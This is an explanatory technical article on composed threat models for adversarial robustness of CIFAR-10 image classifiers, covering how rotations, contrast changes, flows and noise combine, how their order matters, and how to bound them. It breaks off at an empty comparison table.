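# Composed image transformations as threat models for adversarial robustness

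## What a composed threat model is and why single perturbations fall short

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Today it is nearly always a neural network. Much of the research on how classifiers fail uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and ship. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unseen test photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is stricter, because it requires the label to stay correct even when someone deliberately alters the photograph, as long as a person would still take the altered picture for the original.

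*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is visually similar to the original x but gets a different label from the classifier. A computer can quickly check whether the labels differ. Visual similarity has no precise definition, because that would take a formal account of human perception, so researchers replace it with something computable called a threat model, which is the set of altered versions of an input that an adversary may produce. Every robustness figure is relative to such a set. Without one, the adversary could swap the image for any other image, as *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) points out.

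A composed threat model builds this set by applying several small transformations in sequence, such as a slight rotation, a slight change in contrast and a little noise. The purpose is to approximate the perceptual neighbourhood, the images a person would judge nearly the same as the original, more closely than any one kind of change can.

### Attack and proof inside the usual ball

Most work uses a simpler set, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the adversary may change each of an image's 3,072 numbers (32×32 positions, three colour channels) by at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for this ball and 20 for a ball that limits Euclidean distance instead. RobustBench is a public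 leaderboard that runs the same standard bundle of four attacks (AutoAttack) on every model.

The test is old, but nobody has solved it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is about 100%, while its own best model reached 74% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that model first on the leaderboard.

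A number like 74% comes from attacking. An attack searches the threat model t(x) for one image that the classifier gets wrong, usually by looking for the image y that maximises the model's loss, a score of how badly its output fits the correct label:

$$A(x) = \arg\max_{y \in t(x)} \mathrm{Loss}(x, y)$$

Researchers usually assume white-box access, meaning the adversary has the classifier and can compute its gradients, which show how to change each input value to increase the loss. One misclassification proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack, is therefore an upper estimate of the true figure.

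Verification instead proves that no image in the set changes the label. It can't check every image individually, because with 8-bit pixel values the ball around one CIFAR-10 image can hold up to 17^3072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Verifiers therefore have to analyze whole regions at once. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. It can be well below the true robust accuracy, because a proof method may be too crude to confirm robustness that exists.

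### Where a ball of pixel noise goes wrong

Attacks and proofs both evaluate robustness over a set of images chosen in advance. If that set poorly matches the images people consider similar to the original, a perfect score on it means little. The ℓ∞ ball is a poor match because it excludes some images that people consider similar and includes some that they don't.

If a picture whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1) slides one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice. Yet the first column of white pixels turns black, a change of 1.0, which is the full range and about 32 times the usual radius. Real photographs behave similarly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32×32 pictures, a dog and a horse, after slight rotations and shifts. The copies still looked like the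 originals, but at least one pixel value in each had moved by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. Some of that may come from the black pixels that fill the gap when a picture turns or slides. *TaFD* (2026) also classes colour changes among the alterations that keep a picture's meaning but move it far in pixel distance.

A bigger ball does not solve the problem, because a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the flat grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. The balls around a cat image and a ship image therefore share that grey image, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. At radius 0.87, the balls overlap even more.

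Perturbations can change what people see in an image at ℓ∞ distances well below 0.5. Sharif and colleagues had 99 people label CIFAR-10 images, and average accuracy on untouched images was 91%. It was 79% on images altered within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and tuned to keep a computed similarity score high, and 36% when the images were tuned to lower that score within the same distance. A radius of 0.1 is about three times the customary 8/255, so this result doesn't show that 8/255 is too large. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study at 8/255 with images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people reach only about 90% accuracy on the attacked test set, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The standard ball is therefore slightly too large to guarantee that an image keeps its label, even though it is too small to include a one-pixel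 shift.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no choice of radius helps. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give x a different label, and suppose that a harmless alteration of x, such as a shifted copy, lies farther away than ε*(x). A model trained for a radius up to ε*(x) may still fail on the shifted copy, while a model trained for a larger radius must keep its original answer on an image that people would label differently. The argument applies to any distance that ranks images differently from people. They also prove that constructing a distance without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with such a distance could label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

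Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a robustness proof can be correct but cover the wrong set of changes. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier certified to be at least 87% accurate under every change up to ε = 0.4. They made 100 images within that distance, designed to change what a person sees. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of them, roughly as the certificate would suggest, but agreed with human labellers on 63%. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

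The people who built the attacks already knew this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly measures human perception of similarity. The norm ball remained in use because it is simple to define and easy to search with gradients.

### The proposal: compose small changes

Jordan and colleagues observe that a large enough ℓp ball (the family to which the ℓ∞ ball belongs) covers the whole perceptual neighbourhood, but they object that it is hard to search. An optimiser that adjusts 3,072 numbers separately is unlikely to find the one coordinated pattern of changes that amounts to a two-degree rotation, but it can reach that rotation directly if it adjusts an angle instead. They therefore want to describe the neighbourhood with parameters that standard methods can explore, and they propose doing so by chaining transformations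 of different kinds.

The case for chaining transformations is that people tolerate a small amount of noise in an image, as well as small rotations, shifts and warps, so they probably tolerate a small amount of both at once. By this reasoning, the threat model should include images altered in both ways.

The formal version needs one adjustment. Jordan and colleagues define a threat model as a function that takes a *set* of images and returns a set of images. Applied to a single photograph, the first function t_1 returns everything that the first transformation can produce. The second, t_2, takes that whole collection and returns everything that it can make from any member. With L transformations the full threat model is

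$$t = t_L \circ t_{L-1} \circ \dots \circ t_1,$$

read from right to left, so that t_1 acts first. Each t_i is a component: one parameterised transformation with its own bounds. Any transformation will do as long as gradients can pass through it.

The step from "tolerates each" to "tolerates both" is an empirical assumption that the formula does not support. Jordan and colleagues say only that it is likely. A person who can read small type and can read in dim light may still be unable to read small type in dim light. *NAPPure* (2025) tested a defence for traffic-sign images against four kinds of perturbation at once, and reduced the strength of each to avoid severe changes of meaning.

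Researchers disagree on how much, if at all, to reduce the limit on each change when an adversary combines several. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let an adversary mix two kinds of change within one shared budget, so an adversary that uses 70% of the permitted noise can use only 30% of the permitted rotation. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, call this limit unreasonable and allow the full amount of both. They support this with rotated and shifted images, shown with and without added noise, which they judge people cannot tell apart. This is fair evidence for allowing faint noise on top of a rotation, but much weaker evidence for allowing three or four visible changes, each at its limit.

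Another reason to compose transformations is practical and depends less on perception. Bad weather and poor camera contrast can occur together, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, and images that show several such conditions at once may be hard to collect. Chaining simple models of each condition produces such images artificially.

An alternative to composing transformations is to limit perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the ideal set as all images within some threshold of the original in true perceptual distance. Because nobody can compute that distance, they substitute LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. One bound then covers every kind of change, including kinds that nobody listed beforehand. But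 the boundary depends on a neural network's output, which makes it awkward to search and hard to interpret. A composed set has bounds that are easier to understand, such as a rotation of at most ten degrees, but it contains only what its designer thought to include.

### The running example

The running example is a CIFAR-10 photograph x with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The adversary may rotate it by up to 10 degrees either way, then multiply its contrast by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, then add noise of up to 8/255 to each value, always in that order. The three bounds come from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), which uses them in a larger threat model that also varies hue, saturation and brightness and lets the adversary choose the order.

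Write R_θ(x) for the photograph rotated by the angle θ. Following Hsiung and colleagues, the contrast change multiplies every pixel value by c and then clips the result, which means cutting anything below 0 or above 1 back to that range. Each component alone gives a single-component set:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = \{R_\theta(x) : |\theta| \le 10^\circ\}$$

$$S_{\text{con}}(x) = \{\mathrm{clip}(c\,x) : 0.7 \le c \le 1.3\}$$

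$$S_{\text{noise}}(x) = \{\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$$

The last of these is the standard ℓ∞ ball, restricted to valid images. The other two can move an image far outside that ball. Setting contrast to 0.7 lowers a white pixel's value by 0.3, more than nine times the noise bound, and a 10-degree rotation moves the corners of a 32×32 image almost four pixels.

The union is the weaker way to combine the three. The adversary looks at the photograph, picks one component and uses only that:

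$$U(x) = S_{\text{rot}}(x) \cup S_{\text{con}}(x) \cup S_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

Tramèr and Boneh study this adversary, who chooses the most damaging type of change for each input. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains models against an adversary who chooses among several norm balls in the same way.

The composed set allows all three in sequence:

$$T(x) = \{\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{clip}(c\,R_\theta(x)) + \delta) : |\theta| \le 10^\circ,\ 0.7 \le c \le 1.3,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$$

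Rowe and colleagues picture a similar set, built from rotations, shifts and noise, as a small noise ball around every permitted rotated and shifted copy of the image. The permitted values of θ, c and δ together form the parameter box, which has 3,074 dimensions, one for the angle, one for the contrast and 3,072 for the noise.

For example, with rotation fixed at zero, contrast alone can change a pixel value of 0.60 to anywhere between 0.42 and 0.78. Noise alone can change it to between about 0.57 and 0.63. Contrast followed by noise can change it to between about 0.39 and 0.81.

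The composed set contains the union of the single-component sets because each component has a setting that leaves the image unchanged. With c = 1 and δ = 0, T(x) reduces to the set of rotations; with θ = 0 and δ = 0, to the contrast set; and with θ = 0 and c = 1, to the noise ball. Without such settings, T(x) could exclude the plain rotations, for example if the contrast factor had to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, or if the chain included a compression step that always lost some detail.

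A model's true robust accuracy on the composed set therefore cannot exceed its accuracy on the union, which cannot exceed its accuracy on any one component. Measured accuracies sometimes break this ordering because the attack on the larger set failed to find adversarial examples that exist in it.

A composed threat model contains each of its components, but for some pairs it adds very little beyond them. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. A blend of two bounded noise patterns therefore moves its score by a weighted average of what each would do alone, which never exceeds the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh use this to prove that a linear model robust to the union of two norm balls is also robust to their budget-sharing mixtures. The argument fails for noise and rotation, and they prove that in a simple statistical model the mixture is strictly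 stronger than the union, even against linear classifiers and with the shared budget. This is why composed threat models pair a change in pixel positions with a change in pixel values. The gap also appears in real networks. A CIFAR-10 model that Rowe and colleagues trained against the union of noise and rotation-with-shift kept about 50% robust accuracy on that union but 14% on the composition.

Using such a set on an actual model takes six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

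1. Choose the components and their order. Rotation before noise gives a different set from noise before rotation, because rotating an image also blends neighbouring pixels and so smooths any noise already there.
2. Bound each component, and perhaps the total. Ten degrees, 0.7 to 1.3 and 8/255 are choices that somebody has to defend.
3. Check the images that come out, above all those near the corners of the parameter box, where every component is at its limit. This is where the assumption about joint tolerance meets evidence, from computed measures such as LPIPS or from human viewers.
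4. Attack: search the parameter box for a rotation, contrast and noise pattern that together change the label.
5. Verify, where a method exists, that no such combination does.
6. Compare models, under the same components, order, bounds and attack. A robust accuracy from one composed set has no fixed relation to a figure from another.

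## Choosing the transformations and their order

Most published composed sets draw their components from the eight transformations below. The parameter counts are for a 32×32 colour image.

| Component | Effect | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | adds a separate number to every value: x + δ | 3,072 |
| Affine map | moves position p to Ap + t, with one matrix A and one shift t for the whole image | up to 6 |
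| Flow | samples each output pixel from its own displaced position | 2,048 |
| Brightness | adds one number to every value: x + b | 1 |
| Contrast | multiplies every value by one number: cx | 1 |
| Hue | turns every colour by one angle on the colour wheel | 1 |
| Saturation | makes every colour paler or stronger by one factor | 1 |
| Colour function | replaces every colour k by f(k), with one function f for the whole image | 46,875 on a 25×25×25 grid |

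Noise is the most flexible of these components because it can change each pixel value independently. It therefore needs a very small bound to avoid obscuring the image. The other components change pixels in a coordinated way, so they can make much larger changes before a person objects.

### Components that move pixels

The six numbers in an affine map cover rotation, scaling, shearing (slanting) and translation in any mixture. Designers rarely free all six. A rotation, for instance, has the single parameter θ:

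$$A = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

The obvious way to warp an image is to push every source pixel to its new position, but then some output pixels receive nothing and others receive several values. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches inverse mapping instead: for each output pixel, work out which position in the source it comes from and read the value there. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted mean of the four nearest pixels. If the sampling position is (u, v), and pixel q has value x_q and position (u_q, v_q), the result is

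$$\sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)\,(1-|v-v_q|).$$

Suppose the position lies 0.4 pixels to the right of some pixel and 0.4 above it. That pixel gets weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, its right and upper neighbours get 0.24 each, and the diagonal neighbour gets 0.16. Most of the derivations below depend on the weights being non-negative and summing to 1.

A flow replaces the single matrix with a separate horizontal and vertical displacement for each of the 1,024 output pixels. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for flows that make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, and succeeded in 99.56% of attempts on one undefended CIFAR-10 network. An unrestricted flow could scramble the picture by making adjacent pixels sample from opposite directions. To discourage this, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the attack's objective that grows as the displacements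 of adjacent pixels diverge. The penalty doesn't rule any flows out, so it doesn't define a threat model. Jordan and colleagues kept the penalty and added a hard limit on each displacement, and the limit alone determines which images the threat model includes.

### Components that change colours

Multiplying by c is loosely called a "contrast" change. Black stays fixed and white moves furthest, so the whole picture also gets darker or lighter. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, use the same formula and describe it as darkening or lightening. A contrast change that keeps some middle grey m fixed would be c(x − m) + m = cx + (1 − c)m. This is multiplication by c followed by a brightness change of (1 − c)m, so a set with both components can include it.

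Hue and saturation come from the HSV colour model, in which the "value" V is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes an early attack by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) that shifts hue and saturation and leaves V unchanged. Hsiung and colleagues also shift the hue, but multiply the saturation by a factor k. With hue and V fixed, this replaces each channel value r by V − k(V − r), as long as the saturation stays below its maximum. At k = 0.7 the orange-brown (200, 120, 80) becomes the paler (200, 144, 116). Changing hue or scaling saturation has no effect on a grey pixel. The formula in Hsiung and colleagues clips the shifted hue to the range from 0 to 2π. Both ends of that range are the same red, so a large shift will turn many different colours red unless the implementation wraps the hue around, as it should.

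All four of these recolourings apply one rule to every pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi generalise them in an attack called ReColorAdv, which searches over functions f from colours to colours. They store f at the points of a grid in colour space and interpolate between them. A 25×25×25 grid with three numbers per point gives 46,875 parameters, about fifteen times as many as noise has, but the attack has less freedom than that count suggests. Each pixel uses only the eight grid points around its colour, and pixels of identical colour must change identically.

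Few colours repeat exactly in a small photograph, so the restriction is strong only if the grid is coarse and the function smooth. Laidlaw and Feizi encountered this problem in CIELUV, a colour space whose distances roughly match perceived differences. With many grid points along the lightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple. They used 16 points for lightness and 32 for each of the two colour axes, and added a penalty for treating neighbouring colours differently.

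### Why a composition reaches new images

Besides the union, a composed set can contain images that no single component produces. Jordan and colleagues prove this for noise and flow. Let noise change a value by at most δ, and let flow displace a sampling position by at most ε pixels along each axis, with ε no greater than 1. Consider one colour channel, and suppose the image contains two pixels:

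- p lies in a flat area, where all eight neighbours differ from it by less than δ/(2ε);
- q lies on an edge, where some horizontal or vertical neighbour n differs from it by more than δ/ε.

With δ = 8 grey levels (on the 0–255 scale) and ε = 0.4 pixels, these thresholds are 10 and 20. The new image comes from adding δ to p, sampling q from a point ε pixels towards n, and leaving every other pixel unchanged.

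Flow alone cannot produce the new value of p. If the sampling position moves by a and b along the two axes, interpolation changes p by

$$a(1-b)(n_1-p) + b(1-a)(n_2-p) + ab\,(n_3-p),$$

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the three neighbours involved. Write C for the largest difference between p and any neighbour. The size of the change is then at most C(a + b − ab), which is at most 2εC, and this is less than δ because C is less than δ/(2ε).

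Moving q straight towards n changes it by ε(n − q). Because n differs from q by more than δ/ε, the size of this change exceeds δ, so noise alone cannot produce the new value.

Suppose p is a sky pixel at grey level 200 whose neighbours all lie between 195 and 205, and q is an edge pixel at 60 with a neighbour at 110. In the new image, p is 208 and q is 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Flow alone can raise p to at most 203.2, and noise alone can raise q to at most 68.

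The formal theorem in Jordan and colleagues includes the case where the difference at q equals δ/ε, which it should exclude. If the neighbour differs by exactly 20, moving 0.4 pixels towards it changes q by exactly 8, which noise can also do. The lemma behind the theorem correctly uses a strict inequality.

The slip does little harm, because a shorter argument gives the general conclusion under weaker conditions. If flow can raise a pixel to a maximum value of M, flow followed by noise can raise it to M + δ. Flow alone can reach only M, and noise alone can reach only δ above the original value, which is lower than M + δ. So, clipping aside, the composed set is strictly larger for every image that isn't one flat colour. The construction in Jordan and colleagues is still more informative, since it shows that the adversary gains even when no pixel moves further than one component could have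 moved it. The construction relies on noise in flat areas and flow at edges, and they found both kinds of area in all 384 random CIFAR-10 images they checked.

Their experiments, however, allowed flows of up to 1.6 pixels, which the proof does not cover. A flow longer than one pixel can sample beyond the immediate neighbours, so a flat ring around p no longer limits how much flow can change the value at p. This is easy to repair for flows between one and two pixels by requiring all pixels in the 5×5 block around p to differ from p by less than δ. Any interpolated value is a weighted mean of pixels in that block, so it also differs from p by less than δ. For q, one neighbour that differs from q by more than δ is enough, since the flow can now copy that neighbour.

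Laidlaw and Feizi prove a similar result for noise after a contrast change, with a condition that is much easier to meet. In the running example, the result holds for any image with at least two pixels, one of them brighter than 8/0.3, or about 27 grey levels (the noise bound divided by the largest contrast change). For example, darkening pixels at 100 and 200 by the factor 0.7 and then adding 8 to the darker one gives 78 and 140. Noise alone can't move a pixel from 200 to 140, and contrast alone can't produce both values because 140 requires the factor 0.70 and 78 requires 0.78.

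Both theorems concern only the size of the sets. An image outside the union may still get the right label from every classifier, and may look wrong to a person.

### What the order changes

Whether the order matters depends on the pair of components. For noise and a warp, one order is plainly more permissive. Once its parameters are fixed, a warp W with bilinear interpolation replaces each pixel by a weighted mean of source pixels, so it is linear, and

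$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta.$$

Each entry of the warped noise Wδ is a weighted mean of noise values, none larger than the noise bound, so Wδ also stays within the bound. Any image the adversary can produce by adding noise and then warping can therefore also be produced by warping first and then adding noise. This still holds when pixels are clipped to valid values, because a mean of valid values is valid.

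The reverse does not hold, because noise added before the warp cannot always reproduce noise added after it. Suppose W shifts the image by half a pixel, so that each output is the average of two adjacent inputs, and the adversary wants the final image to carry noise that alternates between +8 and −8 along a row. If the noise is limited to ±8 per pixel and added before the shift, an average of +8 requires both inputs to be +8, and the next average of −8 requires both to be −8. This is impossible because the two averages share an input. In general, interpolation smooths away fine-grained noise. Noise added after the warp can also alter the black corners that a rotation leaves behind, while noise added before it cannot.

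With noise and contrast, each order can produce images that the other cannot. Applying contrast first gives cx + δ, while applying noise first gives c(x + δ) = cx + cδ, so the contrast change also rescales the noise. A factor of 0.7 shrinks noise of 8 grey levels to 5.6, and a factor of 1.3 stretches it to 10.4. A pixel at 100 can therefore take values from 62 to 138 if contrast comes first, and from 64.4 to 140.4 if noise comes first. If all the permitted factors were at or below 1, applying contrast first would give the larger set of images, and if they were all at or above 1, applying noise first would.

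A warp and a contrast change give the same result in either order unless pixel values are clipped. For example, if two adjacent pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, a half-pixel shift averages them. Multiplying by a contrast factor of 1.3 first gives 1.17, which is clipped to 1, and 0.65, so the shift then produces 0.825. Shifting first gives 0.7, which the contrast change raises to 0.91. With this factor, the difference appears only in bright parts of the image, where the contrast change pushes values above 1.

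Two affine maps generally don't commute either. Shifting by t and then rotating moves a point p to R(p + t) = Rp + Rt, whereas rotating and then shifting moves it to Rp + t. The results differ by the distance between t and its rotated copy, which is

$$2\,\|t\|\sin(\theta/2).$$

For a 3-pixel shift and a 10-degree rotation, the two orders differ by 6 × sin 5°, or about 0.52 pixels. The adversary can often cancel this difference by choosing another shift. If the designer limits the length of the shift, both orders give the same set of maps, since rotating a shift doesn't change its length. If the designer instead limits the horizontal and vertical parts to 3 pixels each, the sets differ a little, because rotating the shift (3, 3) by 10 degrees gives about (2.4, 3.5), which is outside the limits.

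Experiments give mixed evidence on whether order matters. Hsiung and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) with noise and one other transformation, such as rotation, in both orders. On a model trained to resist noise, rotation followed by noise changed 60.6% of the correct answers to wrong ones, against 52.5% for noise followed by rotation. When a contrast change replaced rotation, the figures were 58.2% and 48.8%. Jordan and colleagues, however, report that order had no significant effect on how well their attacks worked.

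Part of the disagreement probably comes from the search. Hsiung and colleagues tune one component at a time, in the order of application, so noise can adapt to the rotation only if it is applied afterward. Jordan and colleagues tune all the parameters together. The contrast result also points to the search, because the gap is as wide as for rotation even though neither order gives a larger set, so the size of the set can't be the whole explanation. When the attack may also choose the order, as in Hsiung and colleagues' work, the threat model grows to the union of the composed sets for every permitted order.

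### Merging the warps and interpolating once

In the algebra above, a rotation followed by a shift is one movement of points. If a program instead rotates the image, stores the result and then shifts that, it interpolates twice and does something different. For example, shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting that half a pixel back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The two shifts cancel, so the row should be unchanged, but the bright pixel has lost half its value, a drop about sixteen times the noise bound in the running example.

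This blur matters for a threat model because no parameter controls it. A classifier might fail because of the blur, and the experimenter would then blame the shift. Storing the intermediate image also discards whatever has left the frame. For example, shifting a photograph three pixels right and then three pixels left leaves three blank columns. *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks* (2016) attributes such boundary effects to discarding the geometry once the output image exists, and keeps the warp's parameters instead. *DeSTNet* (2018) also passes on parameters, because repeated resampling causes boundary artefacts and reduces image quality.

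The remedy is to multiply matrices before touching any pixels. Writing a position as (u, v, 1) turns a shift into a matrix multiplication as well, so a 3×3 matrix can represent any affine map, and a chain of them is a product. A rotation about the image centre m followed by a shift t, for example, is

$$G = T_{t}\,T_{m}\,R_\theta\,T_{-m},$$

where T with a subscript denotes the shift by that amount, and the rightmost matrix acts first. The program inverts G, finds the source position of each output pixel and interpolates once. The order of the matrices still matters, by the half pixel computed above, but the extra blur is gone.

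*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) combines its geometric transformations into one map and interpolates once, specifically to avoid gradual degradation, and collects the colour changes in a 4×4 matrix. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a threat model that also combines rotation, translation, shearing and scaling into one map, followed by a single interpolation and then contrast and brightness changes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also uses a single affine map for rotation, scale and shift before its brightness changes. Merging colour steps moves any clipping between them to the end, which slightly changes the set of possible images for very bright and very dark pixels.

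A flow can also be merged into the warp. If the flow comes after the affine map, the output pixel at p takes its value from the source at G⁻¹(p + f(p)), where f(p) is the flow's displacement at p, and one interpolation is again enough. Adding noise between two warps would prevent merging them, because the program would have to compute the intermediate image first.

All this favours the order in the running example, which applies the warps together, then the colour changes, then the noise. Combining the warps avoids needless blur, though even a single interpolation smooths the image a little, which complicates certificates based on random rotations. Placing the noise after the warps is more permissive than placing it before them. The noise bound also stays easy to interpret, because the final image differs from a rotated and recoloured photograph by at most 8/255 in any value.

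### Which components to include

The choice of transformations should start with the deployment setting. A camera above a conveyor belt may see objects at every angle under steady light, so its threat model needs rotation but hardly needs changes in brightness. A threat model for traffic signs needs both, but a large hue shift would be a poor choice because colour is part of a sign's meaning. Laidlaw and Feizi object to earlier colour attacks for a related reason, which is that those attacks produced images with green skies and purple grass. Where no simple formula describes the expected change, a learned model can serve as one of the composed transformations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* trains a model of darkening on one collection of traffic signs and uses it to train classifiers on another.

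Gradient-based attacks also need components that gradients can pass through. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) showed how to do this for warps by differentiating the interpolation weights with respect to the sampling position. Between two adjacent pixels with values a and b, the interpolated value changes at the rate b − a, and this rate jumps when the position passes the second pixel. The derivative also depends only on the pixels right beside the sampling position, so it poorly predicts the effect of a rotation of several degrees. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls the bilinear sampler inherently unreliable. For hue, Laidlaw and Feizi found the derivative of the conversion from RGB to HSV so discontinuous that they substituted an approximation. These defects matter less for a component with one parameter, because an attack can try many values.

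Some components add little when combined with others. Two rounds of noise at 8/255 are equivalent to one round at 16/255. A flow can copy any rotation that moves no pixel beyond the flow's limit. On a 32×32 image, a flow limit of 1.6 pixels along each axis covers rotations of up to about 5.6 degrees. A 10-degree rotation exceeds that limit because it moves the corners by up to 2.9 pixels along one axis. Similarly, the colour function can reproduce any contrast change that moves no colour beyond the function's limit.

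A transformation can help the attack's search even if it adds no new images to the threat model. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow attacks tend to shuffle pixels within small regions and do not produce global changes of shape, whatever the weight on the smoothness penalty. An attack that uses only flow may therefore never find a three-degree rotation that its threat model contains. Giving rotation its own parameter makes it easy to find.

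The practical test of a component is how much it adds to the ones already chosen. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained against noise. Noise alone reduced its accuracy to 53.6%, and noise combined with the colour function reduced it to 22.0%. When the attack already combined noise and flow, adding the colour function lowered accuracy only from 8.6% to 5.7%, though it could have fallen by at most 8.6 points.

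Extra parameters also make the search harder. Rotation and contrast add only two parameters, which an attack can cover with a fine grid, but noise, flow or a colour function adds thousands and leaves gradients as the only practical guide. Against the same model, Laidlaw and Feizi found that raising the number of search steps from 100 to 300 barely changed accuracy under noise alone (53.8% and 53.6%), but lowered accuracy under noise and colour together from 29.0% to 22.0%. A designer who adds a component with many parameters without adding search steps may therefore report a model as more robust than it is.

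## Setting bounds on each transformation and on the whole

The simplest way to bound a composed set is to give every parameter its own interval, as the running example does with 10 degrees, 0.7 to 1.3 and 8/255. These intervals limit what each component does to the image it receives, but they don't directly limit how much the final image differs from the photograph, because every component after the first works on an already changed image. A sequence can therefore stay within all its intervals and still produce images that the designer meant to exclude.

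### How permitted changes add up

Additive components are the easiest case. Noise of radius ε₁ followed by noise of radius ε₂ can change a pixel value by up to ε₁ + ε₂, since the adversary can push the same pixel in the same direction twice. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* when they ran existing attacks in sequence, each starting from the previous attack's output. After three noise attacks of 8/255, a pixel could be 24/255 from its original value.

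Rotations about the same centre add up too, so two rotation components of up to 10 degrees each allow a rotation of up to 20 degrees. The second rotation can come from the defence. Engstrom and colleagues tested a defence that classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. Their adversary could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and the defence by up to 15 more, so the network could receive images rotated by up to 45 degrees.

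A later component can also magnify an earlier one. Suppose an image y differs from the photograph x by at most d in every value, and a component T with fixed parameters then acts on y. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|T(y)-x\|_\infty \le \|T(y)-T(x)\|_\infty + \|T(x)-x\|_\infty \le L\,d + b,$$

where L is the largest factor by which T can stretch the difference between two images, and b is the most that T can change x by itself. Noise, brightness changes, clipping and bilinear warps all have L = 1. A contrast factor of 1.3 has L = 1.3, which is how noise of 8/255 grew to 10.4/255 in the previous section. For a pixel at 0.5, the contrast change alone adds 0.15, and the stretched noise adds another 0.041. The designer allowed the first part, but allowed only 0.031 for the second.

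Placing the noise last prevents the contrast change from stretching it beyond 8/255. If the noise has to come first, a bound of (8/1.3)/255, or about 6.2/255, keeps the stretched noise within 8/255 at every permitted contrast, but it is stricter than necessary when the contrast factor is below 1.3. Dividing 8/255 by the factor actually used gives the exact bound, and produces the same images as placing the noise last, apart from differences caused by clipping.

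For warps, displacement is a more useful measure than pixel differences. If the pixels of a 32×32 image have coordinates from 0 to 31, the centre is at 15.5, and a corner is 15.5 pixels from it along each axis. A rotation of 7.5 degrees moves that corner along one axis by

$$15.5\,(1-\cos 7.5^\circ+\sin 7.5^\circ) \approx 2.2 \text{ pixels}.$$

Jordan and colleagues allow exactly this rotation, along with a flow of at most 1.6 pixels. They bound the two separately because a permitted rotation may move pixels near the border further than the flow limit allows. Their threat model permits this because it lists rotation as a separate component, so the 1.6-pixel limit applies only to the flow and not to a pixel's total movement. They also allow a shift of up to 3.2 pixels. With all three at their limits, a corner can move about seven pixels along one axis, more than a fifth of the image's width.

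The 30-degree rotation and 3-pixel shift that Engstrom and colleagues allow can together move a corner about 15 pixels in a straight line. A designer can cap the total displacement by merging the warps into one map, as the previous section described, and limiting how far that map moves any pixel. With a cap of four pixels along each axis, a 7.5-degree rotation would leave 1.8 pixels at the corners for shift and flow combined.

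Limits in pixels, unlike limits in degrees, also depend on the image's resolution. The same 7.5-degree rotation moves the corner of a 224×224 image by 15.5 pixels along one axis, nearly ten times the flow limit. Engstrom and colleagues therefore limit shifts to roughly a tenth of the image's width, using 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide.

### Limits in published threat models

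These are the limits that four studies used on CIFAR-10:

| Component | Jordan and colleagues | Hsiung and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues | Tramèr and Boneh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
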